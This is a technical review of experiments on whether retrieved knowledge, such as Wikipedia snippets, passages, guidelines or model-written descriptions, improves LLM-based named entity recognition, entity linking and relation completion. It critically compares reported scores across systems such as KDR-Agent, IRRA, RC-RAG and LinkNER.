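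It is also unclear how often the search returned the wrong article. According to the README for the released code, *KDR-Agent*, when a query is ambiguous or finds nothing, the program tries candidates from a disambiguation page or the search results. In the published description, however, a failed query adds nothing. If the reported scores come from the released code, some snippets may have been about the wrong subject, and the measured gain is an average over helpful and misleading pages.

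### Do the reported error rates fit the F1 scores?

Mu and colleagues report that the review and correction stage reduces errors. On NCBI, wrong boundaries fall from 22.03 to 9.18 per 100 predicted names, spurious names from 16.44 to 5.57, and missed names from 49.62 to 17.78, yet F1 rises by only 3.5 points.

These error rates imply an F1 score that we can compare with the reported one. Before the review, 100 − 22.03 − 16.44 = 61.53 of every 100 predictions are right. The number of true names is the sum of those found correctly, those found with wrong boundaries and those missed, which is 61.53 + 22.03 + 49.62 = 133.18. F1 equals twice the number of correct predictions divided by the total of predictions and true names:

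$$F_1=\frac{2\times 61.53}{100+133.18}=0.528$$

The same calculation for the other datasets, which also have type errors, gives the following results.

| Dataset | F1 implied by error rates, before → after review | F1 in the ablation, before → after review |
|---|---|---|
| NCBI | 52.8 → 80.3 | 75.9 → 79.4 |
| OntoNotes | 52.1 → 64.3 | 70.2 → 71.9 |
| Twitter | 43.3 → 66.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |

Only the NCBI figure after the review roughly agrees. More lenient counting does not explain the mismatch, because even if every wrong boundary counted as correct, the NCBI score before the review would be 71.7, still below the reported 75.9. The error rates may come from a different sample or use unstated definitions. The ablation, which shows a gain of 1.7 to 3.5 points, is the safer guide to the review's effect.

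Asking a model to check its work can also make extraction worse. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that open-ended correction caused a notable drop in recall. The study switched to separate checks for spurious names, missing names and wrong types, similar to KDR-Agent's fixed list of errors.

### IRRA: finding names first and looking them up afterwards

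*Handling Missing Entities in Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes IRRA, a system that first finds names and then uses retrieval only to correct the types assigned to them. This separation makes the effect of the retrieved text easier to see. Both stages use Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

The first stage uses two fine-tuned extractors. To train the second, Cai and colleagues replaced type names in the training data with synonyms and broader terms, such as "institution" for "university". They ran the first extractor on the altered data and trained the second to extract what the first missed.

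In the second stage, IRRA prompts Llama 3 to choose a type for each name. It first sends the query "What is" followed by the name to a dense retriever, which returns 20 passages. Another model reads the query together with each passage and reranks the passages. The prompt contains the top passage (at most 512 tokens), the original sentence and the list of types.

The main test was CrossNER, which covers artificial intelligence, literature, music, politics and science. The scores below are for all five fields together.

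| Extractors | Information used to correct types | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | No correction | 49.1 | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Both | No correction | 69.4 | 49.5 | 57.4 |
| First only | Retrieved passage | 53.6 | 72.8 | 61.3 |
| Both | Annotation guidelines | 59.0 | 63.8 | 61.2 |
| Both | Retrieved passage | 63.4 | 68.5 | 65.7 |

Retrieved passages beat annotation guidelines, the rules for deciding what counts as each type, by 4.5 points. Both corrections had drawbacks, however. With passages, recall fell from 69.4 to 63.4, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the second stage changing correct labels that the first had given to difficult names. They did not try passages and guidelines together. They also did not ask the model to reconsider the types without extra information, so the 8.3-point gain over no correction may come partly from having the model reconsider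 them.

Retrieving more passages slightly lowered F1, from 65.7 with one passage to 65.3 with two and 64.8 with three. The query also leaves out the rest of the sentence, so the search can return passages about the wrong meaning of a name. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a text about fruit mentions "Apple", the search returns passages about technology, and the model changes the type to company. Retrieval helped most when the first stage had chosen the wrong type, and added noise when it had chosen the right one. This is a reason to look up only doubtful names, as *MAKAR* (2025) does with web searches for names in text that comes with images.

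CrossNER's sentences come from Wikipedia, and Cai and colleagues filled their database with text from similar sources. They do not report how often a retrieved passage contained the test sentence, so the overlap problem that affects KB-NER may also affect IRRA.

The researchers also tested the system on Few-NERD, a dataset with many narrow entity types, using Wikipedia as the source. F1 rose from 41.3 for the basic Llama 3 extractor to 61.4 for the full system. Recall nearly doubled, from 29.6 to 56.0, while precision barely changed. It is unclear how much Wikipedia contributed, because the first stage is the part that raises recall and the researchers did not repeat the ablation on this dataset. They suspect that the score would have been higher with text from each field instead of Wikipedia.

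### Drawing knowledge out of the model

Sometimes a model has learned what a name refers to but does not use that information. In *DE-NER*, Zhang and Liu (2026) try to bring it out through a dialogue between models, without retrieval. One model first labels the sentence. A second, smaller model generates a question about a likely mistake, and a third call generates the answer. After two to four questions, the first model labels the sentence again with the dialogue in its prompt.

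For example, a biomedical sentence states that certain cells lack "Sp1", and GPT-3.5-Turbo first misses the name. The questioner then asks what role Sp1 plays. After receiving the answer that Sp1 is a transcription factor that regulates gene expression, the model correctly labels it as a protein. A Wikipedia snippet could have supplied the same fact.

Zhang and Liu trained the questioner without human labels. They ran several dialogues for each sentence and used the labels produced by more than half of them as a provisional answer. They then trained the questioner on the questions from the dialogue whose result came closest to that answer. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, F1 rose from 70.58 to 74.35 on CoNLL-2003 and from 47.65 to 51.70 on GENIA, a biomedical dataset.

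On CoNLL-2003, the largest gain was in the miscellaneous class, where F1 rose from about 21 to about 50 after two questions. This class is a loose mixture, so the questions may have clarified the task as much as they supplied facts. For GENIA, the final prompt also includes an instruction to follow the GENIA annotation guidelines but not the guidelines themselves, so the model has to recall them from training.

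### Definitions and labelled examples

A developer can also improve the description of the task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goldsmith*, start with 15 texts labelled by experts and use GPT-5.5 to rewrite the task definition until the model's labels match the experts'. For each text, the program calculates a loss, a number that grows with the errors. Apart from a few small penalties, it is

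$$L = 0.75\times\frac{1.2\,m+1.0\,e}{2.2}+0.25\,t$$

where *m* is the share of the experts' names that the model missed, *e* is the share of the model's names that the experts did not mark, and *t* is the share of correctly bounded names with the wrong type. Suppose the model reads "Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in Bellevue", labels Bezos correctly, calls Amazon a location and misses Bellevue. Then *m* is 1/3, *e* is 0 and *t* is 1/2, which gives a loss of 0.26. GPT-5.5 examines the worst failures and proposes new definitions, and the program keeps one only if the average loss falls.

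The best definition reproduced the experts' labels on 14 of the 15 texts. By itself, it raised F1 only from 72.35 to 72.83 on new texts from OpenNER, a collection covering 52 languages in this experiment. Labelled examples helped much more: in a separate test on 500 texts using the improved definition, adding the 14 most similar examples from a pool of correctly labelled texts raised F1 from 72.33 to 80.26. With more than 14 examples, the score fell slightly.

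Li and colleagues credit the definition with a much larger effect, because the full system, which also uses retrieved examples and human corrections, falls from 81.74 to 66.61 with the original definition. But the original definition scored 72.35 without the examples and corrections, so adding them would have to lower its score by almost six points. That is hard to reconcile with how much examples help elsewhere in the study.

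### Errors that no encyclopedia can correct

In the invented sentence about APC mutations, leaving out "APC" is sensible but would count as an error in the NCBI corpus. Its annotators followed a medical thesaurus that lists "adenomatous polyposis coli" as the name of a disease, and they marked "APC" even where it refers to the gene. The system would score 100% precision but only 50% recall. A correct Wikipedia article could make the system more likely to leave out "APC" because it describes APC as a protein.

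Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, tested how much such rules matter. They ran GPT-4o on the NCBI corpus with a short prompt, then with the corpus's own guidelines, and then with guidelines the model had revised after comparing its labels with the correct ones. F1 rose from 57 to 67 and then to 73. Matches had to have exact boundaries, but the four disease categories were ignored. The original guidelines raised precision from 59 to 82, but recall only from 54 to 57.

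Kim and colleagues also sorted the disease mentions that GPT-4o tended to miss. Ambiguous abbreviations accounted for 50.9%, and an encyclopedia might help with some of these, such as "DM" for myotonic dystrophy. Another 17.7% were general words such as "tumor", 10.0% were descriptions such as "early death" and "broad great toes", and 7.2% were terms for genetic abnormalities. These last three groups, about a third of the missed mentions, depended mainly on what the corpus's annotators counted as a disease, which an encyclopedia article would not show.

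Even the meaning of a basic type can change between datasets. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) gives a prompt for the NoiseBench dataset that includes countries among locations, but geopolitical entities are organisations under the rules of Universal NER, a multilingual collection. Other conventions determine where a name begins and ends. *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) notes that the OntoNotes guidelines exclude "the" from "the US". It also notes that the corpus includes possessive endings in some names but not others, an inconsistency that a model cannot reliably match.

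Models do not always follow the rules they are given. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same guidelines as the human annotators. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, had an average F1 of 49.7 against a human annotator, while human annotators scored 74.1 against each other. GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262 names in one English dataset where people had marked 682. The researchers found that the models overlooked the rule about geopolitical entities. They did not try to improve the prompt, so a better one might raise these scores.

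The gap between prompted and fine-tuned models also suggests that prompted models miss labelling conventions. KDR-Agent with GPT-4o scored 83.34 on CoNLL-2003, below the 88.76 that the best competition system reached in 2003 with far less knowledge of the world. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) lists fine-tuned models with 93.64 on CoNLL-2003 and 92.07 on OntoNotes, where KDR-Agent scored 71.85. The fine-tuned models learned each dataset's conventions from its training examples. Lack of knowledge about people and places is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap on news.

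The next table shows what share of the gap to a perfect score each kind of help removed.

| Study, model and test | Help added | F1 before | F1 after | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o, NCBI | Original guidelines | 57 | 67 | 23% |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o, NCBI | Revised guidelines | 57 | 73 | 37% |
| Mu and colleagues, GPT-4o, NCBI | Wikipedia snippets | 76.2 | 79.4 | 13% |
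| Cai and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, CrossNER | Guidelines in a correction step | 57.4 | 61.2 | 9% |
| Cai and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, CrossNER | Retrieved passage in a correction step | 57.4 | 65.7 | 19% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5, OpenNER | Improved definition | 72.4 | 72.8 | 2% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5, OpenNER | 14 labelled examples | 72.3 | 80.3 | 29% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because KDR-Agent already had definitions and examples before it added Wikipedia. But the results for revised guidelines and labelled examples suggest that roughly a third of the shortfall on these tests comes from conventions. This estimate is uncertain because a similar example may also show the model what a name refers to. The true share could be higher, since neither method teaches every rule.

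CrossNER was the only dataset on which retrieval outperformed guidelines. Many of its types depend on facts about the entity, such as whether a person is a politician or a writer, and a short passage often states those facts. OpenNER has only three broad types (people, organisations and locations), so a model often knows enough about the entity and needs to learn how the annotators labelled borderline cases.

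### Do stronger models still gain from retrieval?

No published test from 2026 appears to compare a current frontier model on named entity recognition with and without looking names up in an encyclopedia. Li and colleagues come closest with GPT-5.5, but they retrieve labelled examples instead of facts. Mu and colleagues tried KDR-Agent with several models but ran the ablation only with GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

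DE-NER gives some indirect evidence that stronger models need less help with familiar tasks. On CoNLL-2003, two questions raised F1 by 3.4 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo but by only 0.7 with the stronger GPT-4o-mini. The 0.7-point gain could be due to chance, since the GPT-3.5-Turbo scores varied by about a point between runs. The models may also have seen CoNLL-2003 in training, because it is old and widely used. A stronger model can still gain a lot when the entity types are unfamiliar. On restaurant queries, which Zhang and Liu added to reduce the risk that the models had already seen the data, the same method raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 35.1 to 42.4.

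A better model already knows more about well-known entities, so a snippet on them adds less. But it can also write better queries and may be better at ignoring an irrelevant article, which could make each lookup more useful. The 3.2 points that Wikipedia added on disease names with GPT-4o could therefore be smaller or larger with a better model. IRRA's 4.5-point advantage for retrieved passages over guidelines comes from a model with 8 billion parameters, so it probably doesn't show how much a frontier model would gain. The same is probably true of the 2023 result in which background text from GPT-3 helped a smaller model.

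Retrieval should still help with new or rarely mentioned names, which models learn little about in training. The datasets in Mu and colleagues' ablation are years older than GPT-4o, so they contain few names too new for it to know. Repeating the ablation with a current model on newly published text would show whether Wikipedia still adds useful knowledge, provided that the researchers count names with a Wikipedia article separately from those without one.

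## How does retrieval help to link names and to find relations?

A system can often label a name correctly without looking it up, but an entity linker has to return a particular entry, so it cannot work without the knowledge base. Most linkers work in two steps. A retriever shortlists the entries that the name might refer to, called candidates, and a selector compares them with the text and picks one. Relation completion also depends on retrieval, because its input is only a name and a relation.

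### Shortlisting entries and choosing one

Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, used a language model to select the entity and varied the retriever. The prompt is a multiple-choice question containing the passage, with the name marked, and 16 candidates, each with an ID, a title and a short description. The model replies with an ID or "None of the candidates". For "The boat went up the Amazon", the candidates would probably include the river, the company and the rainforest, and the descriptions would let the model connect "boat" with the river.

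One of the retrievers sends the name to Wikipedia's own search and uses the first three sentences of each article's summary as the description. Another runs BM25, a word-matching formula, over a list of candidates supplied with the test data, and adds words near the name to the query. The last is VERBALIZED, a dense retriever trained for entity linking. The test data, called ZELDA, includes news, web pages, tweets, Reddit posts and names that don't refer to the best-known person or thing with that name.

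With BM25 and no training, the system reached an F1 of 86.3, compared with a previous best of 82.3. Replacing BM25 with the trained retriever raised the score to 88.5. A developer can therefore get most of the improvement without training a retriever, which would need updating as the knowledge base changes.

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *LLMAEL*, Xin, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 70B to choose among ten candidates from BLINK, an older trained linker, using the candidates' Wikipedia abstracts. Averaged over four datasets, Llama chose correctly 77.4% of the time, compared with 84.9% for BLINK's own selector. Xin and colleagues suspected that similar candidate names confused the model. Polat and colleagues' selectors included newer models such as GPT-5.4-mini, but the two studies also differ in their prompts, retrievers and most of their test data, so better models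 may not be the only reason for the different results.

Descriptions had already helped models trained to choose the right entry. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020) introduced GENRE, a linker that generates the entry's title without reading any descriptions. *Entity Disambiguation via Fusion Entity Decoding* (Wang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) introduced FusionED, which reads the text together with each candidate's description before it chooses. FusionED scored about 1.5 points higher than GENRE on the ZELDA benchmark.

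### When no candidate is right

A shortlist can lack the right entry because the knowledge base has none or because the retriever missed it. "None of the candidates" is the correct reply in both cases, but a new entry is needed only if the knowledge base has none. If the retriever missed an existing entry, the system should search again.

The usual score covers only names that have an entry, and it counts every "none" as an error. Polat and colleagues added a score that rewards "none" when the shortlist lacks the right entry. If *R* is the number of right decisions, including correct uses of "none", and *W* is the number of wrong ones, the score is

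$$F=\frac{R}{R+\tfrac{1}{2}W}$$

The BM25 system scored 90.7 on this measure. Each error counts only half, so a score of 90.7 means about 83% of decisions were right, and we can't compare it with the 86.3 above. The measure also evaluates only the choice from the shortlist, so a system whose retriever never found the right entry would score 100 if its selector always answered "none".

Models have trouble answering "none" when a name has no entry, particularly with historical texts, which mention many such people. For example, a shopkeeper in an old newspaper may share a name with a politician who has an entry. *Beyond Single-Negative Preference* (2026) reports that a retrieval stage for such texts handled 83% to 89% of names correctly when an entry existed, but only 17% to 41% when none did, because it often returned a plausible entry anyway. Fine-tuning the selector raised accuracy on cases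 involving missing entries from 48.4% to 62.1%.

*It's All About the Confidence* (2026) describes a system that uses two prompts to decide which Wikidata candidate, if any, matches a name. In the first, the model answers yes or no to whether any candidate matches. In the second, it chooses the most likely one. The model must therefore consider "none" before it compares candidates.

### Describing a name before linking it

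In Xin and colleagues' main method, LLMAEL, a language model describes what a name refers to, and a trained linker chooses the matching knowledge-base entry. LLMAEL gives Llama 3 70B the text, asks for more information about the name, and adds the reply to the original text. For a report that George W. Bush had promised to rid "Washington" of discord, the model wrote a few sentences about the US capital and its government buildings.

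The descriptions raised average accuracy over six datasets only slightly, from 81.61% to 81.66% with BLINK, from 82.06% to 82.99% with GENRE and from 85.46% to 85.76% with ReFinED. BLINK reached 84.70% when the description came first, but Xin and colleagues chose this order based on its test results, so the figure is probably too high.

They also fine-tuned ReFinED on texts with descriptions attached. Its accuracy on four datasets rose from 86.89% to 88.15%, but the fine-tuned linker scored 88.17% when tested without the descriptions, so the gain came from the additional training. We can't tell whether the descriptions helped during training, because the comparison lacks a linker fine-tuned on the same texts without them.

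*RAED* (Ghonim, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the description on retrieved Wikipedia text. The system is mainly for entities that the knowledge base lacks. Its retriever looks for 100-word passages that mention the entity, since other articles may mention a new entity before it has its own. A small language model receives the input text and the ten best passages, then generates a title and a one-sentence definition.

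RAED chooses among existing entries by converting the new description and each candidate's description into vectors and picking the closest candidate. For the headline "Soccer Late Goals Give Japan Win Over Syria", RAED with retrieval described Japan as the national football team, while the same model without retrieval described it as an island country.

Ghonim and colleagues fine-tuned four small models with and without retrieved passages. To measure accuracy, they used another model to estimate the probability that a generated description agreed with Wikipedia's opening sentence, minus the probability that it contradicted that sentence. On a scale from −100 to 100, retrieval raised this score by an average of 27.5 points. Average F1 on choosing the right entry rose by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. A description can contain a false detail and still be closest to the right entry. For example, without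 retrieval, one model gave Julia Roberts the wrong middle name and birthday but still described her as an American actress.

The test on new entities used names that first appeared in Wikipedia in 2020, 2021 or 2022, with the generated descriptions as their entries. Retrieval raised the share of mentions whose correct entity was among the top 64 candidates from 51.2% to 57.0% for 2020, from 37.8% to 47.4% for 2021 and from 44.5% to 53.5% for 2022. These figures measure only the shortlist, since the system would still have to choose among the 64.

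Ghonim and colleagues removed the new entities' own articles from the index so that RAED could not copy them. But they built the index from a January 2023 copy of Wikipedia, in which other articles already mentioned these entities. For each entity, they also kept only the ten passages closest to its Wikipedia definition. A truly new entity has no Wikipedia definition to guide this selection and may have few mentions anywhere, so the gains would probably be smaller in practice. RAED also can't detect that an entity is new, so another component would have to decide when to add an entry.

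### Completing (Bruno Zevi, educated at, ?)

A linker only has to find the right entry, whereas relation completion also needs a passage that states a particular fact about the entity. Texts express the same fact in many ways, so a search for "educated at" can miss a passage that says "alma mater". *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026) addresses this with RC-RAG, which uses paraphrases of the relation when searching, summarising and answering.

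In one example, RC-RAG has to find where the Italian architect Bruno Zevi studied, and the expected answer is Sapienza University. GPT-4o mini prepares paraphrases of each relation in advance. For "educated at", they include "studied at", "graduated from" and "alma mater". RC-RAG then runs two searches over Wikipedia. The keyword search requires Zevi's name and at least one paraphrase, so it can find a passage that calls Sapienza his alma mater. The dense search uses the question "Where did Bruno Zevi study?". The system merges the two ranked lists and keeps the top 10 or 20 passages.

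GPT-4o mini next summarises these passages. Its prompt prioritises sentences that contain a paraphrase or mention the expected type of answer, here an organisation, so sentences about Zevi's buildings should drop out. A second language model then answers the question using the summary and the paraphrases.

Alam and colleagues tested RC-RAG on 1,500 facts from Wikidata5M, a large extract of Wikidata. They split the facts into three equal groups by how often the two entities in a fact share a sentence in the Wikipedia passages: fewer than 5 times (long tail), 5 to 19 times (middle), and 20 or more (frequent). Zevi and Sapienza share a sentence three times, so they count as long tail. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched Wikidata's. Systems that retrieve passages used ten.

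| System | Answering model | Frequent | Middle | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Mixtral 8x7B | 57.2 | 38.4 | 16.2 |
| RC-RAG | Mixtral 8x7B | 67.4 | 69.2 | 56.8 |
| No retrieval | Llama 2 7B | 38.8 | 16.4 | 7.8 |
| RECOMP | Llama 2 7B | 52.2 | 49.4 | 40.8 |
| SELF-RAG | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 60.8 | 52.6 | 43.0 |
| RC-RAG | Llama 2 7B | 60.8 | 63.8 | 52.8 |

With Mixtral, RC-RAG gained 40.6 points on long-tail facts but only 10.2 on frequent ones, many of which the model could already produce without retrieval. Alam and colleagues compare RC-RAG with two other systems. RECOMP uses a trained model to compress the passages, and SELF-RAG fine-tunes the answering model to judge what it retrieves. They report that RC-RAG leads RECOMP by 16.0 points and SELF-RAG by 13.8 on long-tail facts, but RC-RAG used Mixtral in this comparison while the other two used the smaller Llama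 2. When all three use Llama 2, the lead is 12.0 points over RECOMP and 9.8 over SELF-RAG, and RC-RAG only ties with SELF-RAG on frequent facts.

A second test used 1,000 facts from the MALT dataset, which consists mainly of entities that have few facts in Wikidata. RC-RAG with Llama 2 scored 58.6, compared with 54.2 for SELF-RAG and 37.1 for RECOMP.

### How much do the paraphrases contribute?

Most of the gain comes from ordinary retrieval and summarising. With Mistral 7B as the answering model, the long-tail score was 8.2 without retrieval, 54.8 with RC-RAG using no paraphrases at any stage, and 56.2 with the full system. The paraphrases added 1.4 of the 48 points gained.

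Across all three groups, they add about 2.5 points. This estimate uses a full-system score of 63.8, which appears in the main results and matches the average across the three equal groups. The overall ablation lists 64.8 instead, which would make the effect larger. Compared with 63.8, removing paraphrases from the summarising prompt lowers the score by 1.1 points, and removing them from the search lowers it by 0.3. Removing them from the answering prompt raises it slightly, to 64.0.

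The paraphrases improve the keyword search itself. Alam and colleagues checked the top ten passages for each of 20 facts by hand and found that the share stating the relation rose from 19.5% to 29.5%, or from about two passages per fact to three. The extra passage may rarely matter, because one clear statement is often enough.

Much of the improvement may also come from GPT-4o mini. Without retrieval, the five answering models scored between 21.0 and 37.3 on the whole set, but with RC-RAG they scored between 59.1 and 64.5. The scores would converge like this if the summary often already contained the answer. GPT-4o mini could have found the answer in the passages or supplied it from memory, and Alam and colleagues did not test how many facts it could complete by itself.

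All five answering models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. The study has no results for a large model, so the gains may differ with a current one, especially on frequent facts.

With RC-RAG, Mixtral scored higher on the middle group of facts, ranked by frequency, than on the frequent group (69.2 against 67.4). In a hand check of 20 facts per group, an average of 2.65 of the top ten passages stated the relation for the middle group, but only 1.9 for the frequent group. Two entities that often appear together do so for many reasons, and most passages that mention both don't cover the relation in question. Well-known names are also more often ambiguous. The drop was concentrated among the most frequent facts in the frequent group.

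The groups also contain different mixtures of relations. Alam and colleagues could not find enough frequent examples of some relations, including "educated at", so they filled the frequent group with examples of other relations. This may explain part of the two-point difference. The count of useful passages is also uncertain because each group has only 20 facts.

### Testing Wikidata facts against Wikipedia

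RC-RAG's questions come from Wikidata and its evidence comes from Wikipedia. Editors and automated programs have copied many Wikidata statements from Wikipedia, and Wikidata5M pairs its entities with Wikipedia descriptions. A fact in this test is therefore much more likely to be in the searched text than a random fact about the world.

This makes the scores a poor guide to how well RC-RAG would fill real gaps in Wikidata. If Wikidata does not record where someone studied, Wikipedia may not mention it either, and no query would find it. The success rate on such gaps is likely to be lower than 56.8%. The test also can't detect errors that Wikipedia and Wikidata share. If someone copied the wrong university from Wikipedia into Wikidata, a system that repeats the mistake is marked correct.

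The test also marks some correct answers as wrong. Wikidata5M accepts only one wording of each answer, so "Chevy Chase" does not match "Chevy Chase, Maryland". Counting close matches as correct raises Mixtral's long-tail score from 56.8 to 61.8. The data also omits some true answers, so a system can lose points for naming another university that the person attended. Alam and colleagues think this is why removing the paraphrases from the last step sometimes helped. Without them, the models listed several answers, so one was more likely to match.

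The overlap affects comparisons between retrieval systems less, because RC-RAG, SELF-RAG and RECOMP all searched the same passages. It favours retrieval most in the comparison with no retrieval. RAED's results have the same weakness, because RAED retrieves from Wikipedia and its reference descriptions are the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles. A fairer test would take facts from an independent source, such as university records, and report results separately for facts that Wikipedia does not contain.

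### Model-written descriptions in relation extraction

In relation extraction, the text states the relation, and outside knowledge only helps the model interpret it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content*, tested this use of outside knowledge on academic papers about language processing. Given two marked terms, such as a method and a task, their system picks one of nine relations or "irrelevant". GPT-5 mini wrote a description of each term, which they added to the input of a small fine-tuned model based on SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text.

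Macro-F1 rose from 67.40 to 68.44 on abstracts and from 67.50 to 67.78 on full papers. Scores varied by about four to five points across the five test splits, so either gain could be due to chance. On abstracts, only three of the nine relations improved, with 117 examples in total. Scores fell slightly on all three of the most common relations, which have 1,301 examples. Macro-F1 still rose because it gives each relation equal weight.

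GPT-5 mini could describe the terms but did poorly at choosing the relations itself. Prompted with examples and reasoning steps, it reached a macro-F1 of 23.83, with a recall of 63.83 and a precision of 20.59. It predicted relations between many terms that the annotators had marked as unrelated, and better descriptions would not necessarily help it match the annotators' criteria.

Zhang and Zhang then replaced a random share of the descriptions to imitate invented details. Macro-F1 was 68.26 with 5% replaced, 65.56 with 10% and 65.23 with 20%. They conclude that the system tolerates some invented content. But the score at 10% is below the 67.40 the model achieved without descriptions, so a fairly small share of bad descriptions could cancel the benefit. The exact threshold is uncertain because scores vary between test splits.

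Random replacement is also a crude imitation of language models' errors. Models usually put an invented detail, like Julia Roberts's false birthday, in an otherwise sensible description of the right term, whereas a randomly replaced description may have nothing to do with the term. The experiment may therefore be a better test of what happens when a lookup returns the wrong article.

### Correcting extracted facts by searching

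A system can also extract triples first and then search for evidence to correct them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this for question answering in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*. Their system builds a knowledge graph, which is a set of triples that share entities. It starts with the entities in the question and adds triples from the model's memory. It then corrects or adds to the graph up to five times. Each time, the model picks a triple, a program turns it into a query for Wikipedia and Google, and the model revises the graph after reading the three best paragraphs.

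For example, one question asks which play was the original basis for Leonard Bernstein's *Symphonic Dances*. The model recalls from memory that the dances are from *West Side Story*. The search returns the fact that *Romeo and Juliet* inspired *West Side Story*, and the model can combine the two facts to reach the answer.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models, searching raised the share of correct answers that appeared in GPT-4o's graph from 25.8% to 48.1%, and the model's accuracy from 24.9% to 43.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 22.6% to 49.4%, but accuracy fell from 25.3% to 23.5%. A model can fail to choose the correct answer even when it is in the graph. Wu and colleagues did not measure how many of the triples were true, so the searches may also have added false triples or replaced correct ones.

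On two other sets of questions, searching added only 1.4 and 2.1 points to what GPT-4o's graph contained. The model already had most of the knowledge those questions required.

These experiments do not test extraction, since the graph starts from a question and the model's memory instead of a document. The method could also harm extraction. If an old company report gives the wrong founding year, a search could replace it with the right one, and the record would no longer match the report. Storing both the original and corrected triples would avoid this.

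### What retrieval adds to event extraction

An event record has several roles to fill, and the sentence with the trigger may mention only some of the participants. In their survey of event extraction, Li and colleagues describe systems that retrieve supporting passages or entity descriptions to fill in the rest. Other systems use a knowledge graph to check that a participant suits its role, for example that the victim of an attack is a person. Systems can also retrieve the list of roles for an event type, or similar events that people have already labelled. Li and colleagues report that retrieved passages and descriptions reduce errors in filling roles, but they do not say by how much.

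Encyclopedia articles are probably more useful for identifying participants than for finding out what happened. An article can show that "Amazon" is a company and could therefore be the buyer in a takeover, but it may not cover a takeover announced this morning. If it describes an earlier takeover and the news report does not name the company being bought, a model could wrongly supply the name from the earlier deal. Other reports from the same day would be more likely to provide the missing name, if the system can identify them as describing the same event.

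## How does a system decide what to look up and how to word the query?

Any system with a search engine must decide whether to search and what words to search for. KB-NER searches Wikipedia for every sentence it labels, while KDR-Agent's planner writes queries only for concepts that seem to need background. Recent experiments on these two decisions mostly use question answering. Of the gains described below, only those for LinkNER, KB-NER and garNER have been shown for extraction.

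### The case against searching every time

Searching for every input takes time, and it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, measured both costs with two open models and an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, answered 68.2% of a set of trivia questions correctly without searching. Five retrieved passages corrected its answer on 9.2% of the questions and spoiled it on 15.8%, so its accuracy fell:

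$$68.2 + 9.2 - 15.8 = 61.6$$

Results depend heavily on search quality. The smaller Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 54.1% to 55.5% with five passages from the Wikipedia index. It reached 84.1% when the same retriever chose from a small pool of passages that had been collected for each question and usually contained the answer.

A system can instead search only when the model seems unsure. Dong and colleagues had the model answer every question without passages first, and they measured its confidence by the average log-probability of the *n* tokens in that answer:

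$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{question, earlier tokens})$$

The system searched only when its confidence, *s*, fell below a threshold. For Qwen3-8B on the trivia questions, this scored up to 5 points higher than the best policy that ignored the question. For Qwen3-32B, it gained only about 1 point over never searching, about a ninth of the 9.2 points that a perfect choice between no passages and five would have gained.

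The first answer also takes almost as long as an answer that uses one passage. If the first answer takes time *a*, an answer with a search takes time *b*, and the system skips the search for a share *s*₀ of its inputs, the average time is *a* + (1 − *s*₀)*b*. This is less than *b* only if *s*₀ is greater than *a*/*b*. If *a* is 90% of *b*, the system has to skip more than nine searches in ten to save any time.

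### LinkNER: getting help with doubtful names

In named entity recognition, the first answer can be much cheaper, because a small extractor can label the sentence and report its own uncertainty. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LinkNER*, used this uncertainty to decide which names to pass to a large model. Their small model considers every short stretch of words in a sentence and, in one version, assigns each possible label *c* an amount of evidence *e*. Its uncertainty, where *C* is the number of labels, is

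$$u=\frac{C}{C+\sum_{c} e_c}$$

*u* is 1 when there is no evidence, and 5/25, or 0.2, when there are five labels (four types and "not a name") and 20 units of evidence. If *u* is above a threshold, LinkNER sends the name and its sentence to GPT-3.5 as a multiple-choice question about the type. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at the point where GPT-3.5 begins to outperform the small model on validation data. For CoNLL-2003 this was 0.4, so LinkNER uses GPT-3.5's answer whenever the evidence totals less than 7.5 units.

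The table gives F1 for the small model, for GPT-3.5 by itself, and for the two together.

| Test data | Small model | GPT-3.5 | LinkNER | Names passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (news) | 92.0 | 67.1 | 93.1 | 3% |
| OntoNotes 5.0 (mixed text) | 88.7 | 51.2 | 89.7 | 2% |
| JNLPBA (biomedical) | 76.4 | 41.3 | 84.6 | 50% |
| TweetNER (tweets) | 75.6 | 55.6 | 77.0 | 73% |
| WNUT'17 (new names in social media) | 51.7 | 42.5 | 73.0 | 85% |

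LinkNER's combination of a small and a large model outperforms either model alone on all five datasets. On news, the small model's uncertainty is usually low, so LinkNER makes few calls to the large model and improves results only slightly. The gain is largest on WNUT'17, whose names do not appear in the training data, but LinkNER sends most of those names to the large model and so saves few calls.

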